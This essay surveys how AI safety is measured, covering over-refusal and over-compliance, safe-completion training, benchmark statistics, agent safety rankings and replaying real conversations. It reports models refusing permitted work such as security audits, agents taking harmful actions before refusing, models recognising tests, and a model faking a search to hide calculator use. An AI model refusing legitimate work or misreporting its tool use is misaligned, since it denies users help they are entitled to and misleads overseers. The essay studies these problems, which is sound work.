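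Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, instead grades the model's answer on whether it would make harm materially easier. The reward is the product of a safety score and a helpfulness score. Serious policy breaches lower the safety score more than slight ones. An answer counts as helpful if it does what the user asked or supports the user's wider goals, for example by suggesting a safer course.

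With invented scores, the fireworks question might come out like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical figures | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| General guidance and where to find the figures | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

General guidance wins whoever is asking. The full answer would win only if the grader gave it a safety score above 0.6.

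OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered a detailed version of this question in full. GPT-5 withheld the figures, referred the user to fire-safety standards, a licensed professional and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier. GPT-5's answer is safer for the public, but it is less helpful than o3's to somebody with a licence and a display to run, for whom it is a milder form of over-refusal.

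Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest, except on malicious requests about crime, where it was slightly less safe. Its safe answers were slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts, and over a point more helpful on malicious prompts, on a scale from 1 to 4.

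That last gain is less impressive than it looks, because the training rewards useful alternatives and the scale scores them 3, compared with 2 for general safety advice and 1 for a bare refusal. The smaller gains on benign and dual-use prompts matter more to ordinary users. A separate comparison on requests related to crime is better evidence, because the human judges never saw OpenAI's policy. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's.

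GPT-5 also scored higher than o3 on safety, by 9 points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones, but the two models differ in many other ways. GPT-5's unsafe answers tended to be less dangerous than o3's, which a simple count of unsafe answers would not show. On prompts about biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have led to moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

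### Whether labels on requests disappear

Safe-completion training still requires labelling requests, because the grader's written policy depends on each request's category. In one case, the policy also depends on intent. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give them even general information it would give anyone else.

However, most of the difficult judgement does move to the answers, which has an advantage. Twenty differently worded questions about fireworks may all lead to the same table of figures, so a grader that recognises the table as dangerous needs no separate label for each wording. Harmless requests benefit too, because alarming words in the question no longer matter if the answer is safe. *OR-Bench* used the same idea when it readmitted flagged requests that had produced safe answers.

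Possible answers are as unlimited as possible requests, and someone has to decide how much detail makes harm materially easier. OpenAI's policy, for example, allows a general account of how car thieves work but not step-by-step help, and many possible answers fall in between. If the grader is too strict about chemistry, the model will learn to give vague answers on the subject, and a test that counts only refusals will not detect this. In one *RefusalBench* analysis of 18 models, half often hedged but still helped with dual-use requests.

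The method also affects only what the model writes. If a separate classifier blocks the exchange, as seems to have happened with Fable 5's medical answers, the user never sees the careful partial answer the model might have given.

### Answering when the model should ask

A model can also over-comply, which means giving a substantive answer when it should have asked a question, deferred to someone else or declined. The request is often harmless, as when a user asks for "the right dose" without naming a drug, or for a summary of a contract they forgot to attach.

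*A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models* (Gupta, 2026) tested one model each from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic on 400 prompts that were vague, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical. Each model received every prompt under two system prompts (the developer's standing instructions), which produced 3,200 responses. A rule-based program sorted the responses into nine categories. The rate of over-compliance ranged from 58.0% to 98.8%. An instruction to seek clarification reduced the rate in only one model, GPT-4.1-mini.

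In the original analysis, Claude Haiku 4.5 flatly refused a series of ambiguous prompts, which no other model did. The prompts had all been sent in the same conversation, so each response could influence the next. Gupta repeated the test with a fresh session for every prompt and three runs of each, and found that the shared conversation had caused the series of refusals. Over-compliance remained common in all the revised results. The mistake shows that earlier turns can make a model refuse harmless prompts, an effect that most over-refusal tests would miss because they send each prompt alone.

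The high rates of over-compliance should be interpreted with some caution. Someone who asks for a good pasta recipe without saying how many people are coming would usually prefer a recipe for four to a question about the number of guests. The revised study sensibly uses both a broad and a strict definition of over-compliance, since reasonable people will disagree about when a model should ask. The models tested are also no longer the strongest available, and two of them, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were already small models when they were released.

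Still, the study shows that over-refusal and over-compliance are separate problems, and a model can have both. It may refuse a safe question about a toxin and then invent an answer to a question that makes no sense. Ordinary helpfulness data could easily encourage such invented answers, because nearly every example pairs a request with a complete answer, and few show a model asking what the user meant. Adding examples of clarifying questions has a risk, though. Ai2's *Broadening the scope of noncompliance*, which describes the CoCoNot dataset, warns that training a model not to comply with some requests can make it reject harmless ones, such as a question about how to break into the car detailing business.

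### Different boundaries for one topic

Even a model that generalised perfectly from one policy would answer some users wrongly, because people in different jobs need different answers on the same topic. The earlier example of a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant was about political persuasion, but the same is true of security.

In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in his own software. The model found a flaw that could be fixed in one line, and then Anthropic's safeguards stopped the work. Anthropic offers exemptions, but the engineer objects that applicants must show identity documents, give up some data-retention protections and wait several business days. He also points out that criminals can use open models with the refusals removed. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) makes a similar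 complaint on behalf of teams that respond to cyberattacks, for whom a refusal during an incident is especially damaging. Bianco writes for Cisco's security business, which has a stake in the subject. Neither article measures how often such blocks occur.

A simple decision rule shows why one boundary can't suit everyone. Let *q* be the probability that answering a particular request leads to harm. Refusing is better when

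q × (cost of the harm) > (1 − q) × (cost of a needless refusal).

If the harm is 1,000 times as bad as a needless refusal, the model should refuse when *q*, the probability of misuse, is above roughly 0.1%. If 1 in 50 anonymous users who ask how a certain exploit works would misuse the answer, *q* is 2% and the model should refuse. If only 1 in 5,000 verified security staff would misuse it, *q* is 0.02% and the model should answer the same question. By the same rule, refusing 20 harmless requests for each harmful one may be worthwhile when the harm is grave, but is hard to justify for a question about pasta or Marfan syndrome.

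Developers can supply the missing context in a system prompt, but models vary in how much they respond to it. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts on five models. Refusal rates varied by no more than 6.7 points for the two Claude models, and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three. A biology laboratory could adapt the more responsive models to its work quite easily, but anyone who copied its system prompt could get the same responses. Checking who the user is protects better against this, but it brings the delays and paperwork that the engineer complained about.

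## What test results show about untested requests

A developer knows how a model did on a few thousand test requests and wants to predict how it will do on the millions that users send. If users' requests came from the same source as the test requests, the developer could make this prediction with elementary statistics. For requests unlike those in the test, the developer needs some reason beyond the score to expect the same behaviour.

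### What a perfect score rules out

If a tester draws 1,000 harmful requests independently and at random and the model refuses them all, its true failure rate, *p*, may still be above zero. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^1000, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.3% and lower when *p* is higher, so the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 0.3%. For *n* requests without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n. A single failure in the 1,000 requests would raise the bound from about 0.3% to about 0.47%.

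AILuminate's official list has 1,000 requests per category, so a perfect result in one category would support an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate for similar requests. SORRY-Bench has only ten per category, so a model that refused all ten could still fail on up to 26% of similar requests.

Even a model that fails on only 0.3% of harmful requests can be expected to fail 3,000 times in a million. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected failures this way, by multiplying a model's failure rate by the number of requests it will receive. The paper also finds that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by a factor of about ten in expected failures.

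The bound holds only if the requests are independent. If the tester wrote 20 requests and reworded each one 50 times, the model might respond the same way to all 50 versions. In the worst case, the test amounts to only 20 independent requests, and the bound is about 14%. The bound also rises if the judge misses failures. If it detects only two thirds of them, the bound for 1,000 requests rises from 0.3% to 0.45%. This is a realistic worry because some guard models misclassify apologies as refusals.

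### The requests a test leaves out

Let *w* be the share of harmful requests in real use that are unlike anything in the test. The overall failure rate is then

(1 − w) × (rate on requests like the test) + w × (rate on the others).

The test bounds only the first rate. The second could be anything from 0 to 100%, so if *w* is 2%, the unfamiliar requests alone could add up to 2 percentage points of failure, whatever the score. The table shows what a larger test would do for a model that never fails it:

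| Requests tested | Bound for requests like the test | Bound for all harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 2.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 2.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 2.0003% |

After about the first thousand test requests, adding more of the same kind barely lowers the upper bound on the overall failure rate. Adding a small number of the missing kind would lower it far more. If the model refused all of 59 requests drawn at random from the unfamiliar 2%, the upper bound on that group's failure rate would be about 5%, and the most the group could add to the overall rate would fall from 2 percentage points to 0.1. However, nobody can draw that random sample without being able to describe the group.

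A model is unlikely to fail on every unfamiliar request, but its failure rate can still be high. In the low-resource languages that Aziz and colleagues tested, three open models failed to refuse 56% of harmful requests on average. At that rate, the unfamiliar 2% would add 1.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate, nearly four times the bound from 1,000 tests with no failures. The share of unfamiliar requests can also grow, because people who want harmful help keep trying until something works, and so tend to end up making the requests the model handles worst.

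A good score in one category is also weak evidence of safety in another. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports a mean safety score of 95.7% on misinformation and 24.3% on privacy and impersonation.

More elaborate statistical guarantees have the same weakness. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) studied models that classify network traffic and output a set of possible answers. The method chooses a confidence threshold so that the set should contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. When the threshold was set on one dataset and tested on another, the sets did not contain the right answer for any of the 2,000 samples in any of the 12 comparisons. Two of the models still kept part of their accuracy, with 77% to 78% of their single best guesses correct.

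### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The Safety Index, which Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026, shows how much a careful public test can cover. It covered 56 models at launch and combines five evaluations. Four are adapted from public ones (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench). The company built the fifth itself to check whether models still refuse when a request uses common techniques for getting round refusals.

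The score gives refusals of harmful requests more weight than answers to harmless ones. Suppose it is a weighted arithmetic mean, with weights of two to one. A model that refused everything would score 67. A model that refused 80% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score 80, and so would a model that refused 90% and answered 60%. Anyone choosing a model for a hospital or a school would want both rates.

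Testing models on harmless requests as well is an improvement on testing for harm alone. *False Floors* (2026) found that the least harmful of the 44 models in its tests refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate.

The index mainly samples novelty in wording, through its adversarial part, rather than novelty in topic, setting or task. Even that part uses common techniques, which developers have had ample opportunity to train against. Most developers will already have labels for the index's topics, such as child abuse, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. Malicious tool calls are planned for a future version, so the index leaves out most of what can go wrong when an agent takes on a new task. Public test requests can also end up in training data, and Anthropic's honeypots showed that a pass means little after training on near-copies of the test.

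Artificial Analysis tests closed and open-weight models in different settings, which affects the comparison between them. It tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) locally without safety classifiers, which sensibly imitates what a determined user could do. A closed model's score may therefore be partly due to a filter, and might not carry over to a product that uses the same model with different filters.

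### Dangerous requests to agents

Another ranking, published two days later, covers some of what the index leaves out. Arena, an evaluation company, took 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave them to 15 open-weight models working as agents, according to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026). The requests involved hacking, fraud and invasion of privacy. Each model received each request five times in a sandbox with no internet connection, and other models judged whether it had helped.

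The agents complied in about 15% of runs, from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They complied more often with fraud (18.9%) than with cyberattacks (11.6%). Models complied 26.9% of the time when they began by using a tool, compared with 2.1% when they began by writing a reply. In 29.5% of cases, the model eventually refused but had already taken some action. A test based only on the final message would count these cases as successes.

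The number of runs can exaggerate the amount of evidence about new requests. Each model was given 735 requests five times each, for a total of 3,675 runs. If MiniMax's model had the same 44.2% chance of complying with every request, it would have complied at least once with 1 − 0.558⁵, or about 95%, of them. The actual figure was 68.3%, so it must comply readily with some requests and rarely or never with others. A tester therefore learns much less from a fifth run of an old request than from one run of a new one, and the sample size for predicting new requests is closer to 735 than to 3,675.

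Requests drawn from real conversations are more realistic than invented ones, but someone still had to recognise them as dangerous before they could enter the test. Arena calls the ranking a preview. The test had no human users who could follow up on a refusal, and it left out closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini.

### A line between one topic and another

The bounds above assume nothing about how a model's behaviour on familiar requests relates to its behaviour on unfamiliar ones. If the two were reliably linked, a developer could use the first to predict the second. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found such a link in models they had trained to behave badly.

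Researchers fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon families, to give dangerous advice on one topic or to flatter users who were wrong. One training example tells a novice skateboarder to start with big flights of stairs and skip the protective gear. The researchers varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings, so that some models barely learned the behaviour and others learned it almost completely. They measured how often each model behaved this way on the training topic and on topics it had not been trained on, such as cookery and home repairs.

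Plotting one raw rate against the other would tend to give a curve, because rates can't go below 0 or above 100%. The probit transform, Φ⁻¹, stretches out the ends of the scale. It converts a rate into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 2.3% becomes about −2. A probit-linear relationship is a straight line between the transformed rates:

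Φ⁻¹(rate on new topic) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on training topic).

For each of 14 pairs of topics, a single line accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the transformed rates across all five models (R² ≥ 0.9). From medical advice to home repairs, R² was 0.97. Most changes to the training settings moved a model along the line without changing the line. A developer who used these changes to reduce the spread of a behaviour would mostly make the model learn the behaviour less well.

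With hypothetical values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that gives bad advice on the training topic 50% of the time would do so on the new topic about 31% of the time. But a model with a rate of 0.1% on the training topic would have a rate of about 0.9% on the new one, nine times as high. When β is below 1, the line is flatter than equality, so very low rates on the training topic predict higher rates on the new one. If refusal worked the same way, a developer whose model had a nearly perfect test score should expect it to do worse on a new topic.

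Nobody has shown that the line holds for safety training, which tries to remove bad behaviour, whereas the training in these experiments taught it. Most of the evaluations also had about 250 questions or fewer. With 256 questions, the correction that the researchers use to avoid infinite values turns a run with no bad answers into a rate of about 0.2%. The evidence for the line is therefore much stronger at rates of 10% or 50% than at the tiny rates that matter in a released model.

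The high R² also overstates how well the line predicts, because the models ranged from almost harmless to almost always unsafe. In a stricter test, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted each line to four models and predicted the fifth. The median R² was 0.94 for flattery but 0.67 for dangerous advice, and in 7 of the 50 tests on dangerous advice the prediction was worse than guessing the fifth model's average. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both behaviours. With that accuracy, a developer can tell that bad advice on medicine will probably extend to home repairs, but not whether a model fails on 0.1% or 1% of requests.

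A developer could use such a line for prediction after measuring the same pair of topics in similar models trained in a similar way. The prediction can fail if the training method changes. When the researchers updated only three layers of the network, the slope from medical advice to home repairs was 0.63 if those were the first three layers and 0.37 if they were the last three. One model may also differ from the others. From extreme sports to medical advice, OLMo's slope was 0.16, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. The measured rate of unsafe answers also depends on the grading instructions. The same answers were rated 25.4% unsafe under one set of instructions and 4.3% under another, although the straight-line pattern held under both.

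The biggest limitation is that fitting a line requires data from the new topic, so there is no α or β for a harm that nobody has tested. A line for one behaviour across topics also doesn't imply that different behaviours are linked, and the correlations between OpenAI's alignment evaluations were weak.

### Held-out categories and automated audits

Holding a category out of training, as Del Pinal and colleagues did with misinformation, tests whether refusal reaches a new topic. The sample size for that question is the number of categories held out, not the number of requests. If a developer held out each of AILuminate's 12 categories in turn and refusal spread to every one, it could still fail for up to 22% of new categories, by the same calculation as before. With SORRY-Bench's 44 categories, the bound would be 6.6%. Both figures generously assume that future harms will resemble a random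 draw from the present list, though they may be missing from it because nobody thought of them.

Developers normally put the held-out categories back before training the model they release, so the experiment tests the training method and not the released model.

Automated audits test the released model, or something close to it. Because another language model invents the situations, an audit can find problems that no list of categories includes. One such audit found a difference between Anthropic's honeypot training and its advice training that the blackmail tests had missed. But the auditor chooses situations likely to reveal problems, so the share of bad transcripts doesn't estimate how often users will encounter them. The auditor also has blind spots, as Anthropic found after the cybersecurity incidents.

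Models can also recognise many tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 to sort its own transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Many of the tests were recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question. This removes one reason for assuming that the model behaved the same in tests as in real use, though it doesn't prove that it behaved differently.

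### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI propose starting from real use instead. They take conversations that users had with the current model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. A grader then counts instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to lying about tool use. The counts serve as a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release, and the same grader later tests that forecast on real conversations with the new model.

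The researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half, it correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, was right 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. This is perhaps the clearest evidence that one model can be safer than another on difficult test prompts but less safe in ordinary use.

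Forecasting the rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's did about as well overall as the replays. The replays did better mainly where rates had changed. Their error was smaller in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half. The worst miss was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, 21 times as many.

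Most of that error came from differences between the replay environment and the live one. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the replay's sampling pipeline (the system that generates the replies) differed from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, which suggests that what people ask ChatGPT changed fairly little from one release to the next. Requests could change more if a model suddenly becomes able to do a new kind of job, because it will attract requests that its predecessor never received. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about such sudden gains in ability.

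Random samples also contain few examples of anything rare. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including one. Harmful requests are fairly rare too. If they make up 1 request in 1,000, a million conversations contain about 1,000 of them, and finding no failures among those gives the same 0.3% bound as the test at the start. Researchers can over-sample risky conversations and correct for it afterwards, but only if they know how to recognise them.

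The study excluded conversations from business accounts, the API and coding tools, and any with a file attached, so its forecasts don't cover many of the settings where agents work. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, a language model simulated the tools' responses. When this model had access to the original session, the code and past tool responses, a second model could barely tell the simulated sessions from real ones.

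Outsiders can make similar but less accurate forecasts from public data. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 2.44 when based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 when based on recent private data.

### Monitoring after release

Checking real conversations after release removes the need to guess what users will ask, but it comes too late for the first people harmed. Developers also can't monitor open-weight models that other people run.

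Checking a model once, early on, is not enough. In OpenAI's data, the median rate of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than it did from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. Developers therefore need to keep checking models in use, and to notice when the mix of requests has changed enough to make an old test out of date.

Some obvious ways to detect a change in a model's inputs don't work well. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) altered the mix of cases that a language model had to decide without altering the cases themselves. Every detector based on the model's confidence or on its internal representation of the inputs missed the change. A standard statistical test that compares how often the model gives each label caught 95% to 99% of the altered streams of cases.

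Counting labels would show a developer that requests about fraud had doubled. It might well miss a new kind of harm, because a classifier without a category for that harm must assign it to an existing category or label it harmless. Llama Guard 3, for example, would label the political manipulation that its categories leave out as harmless, so the monthly count of unsafe requests would not change.
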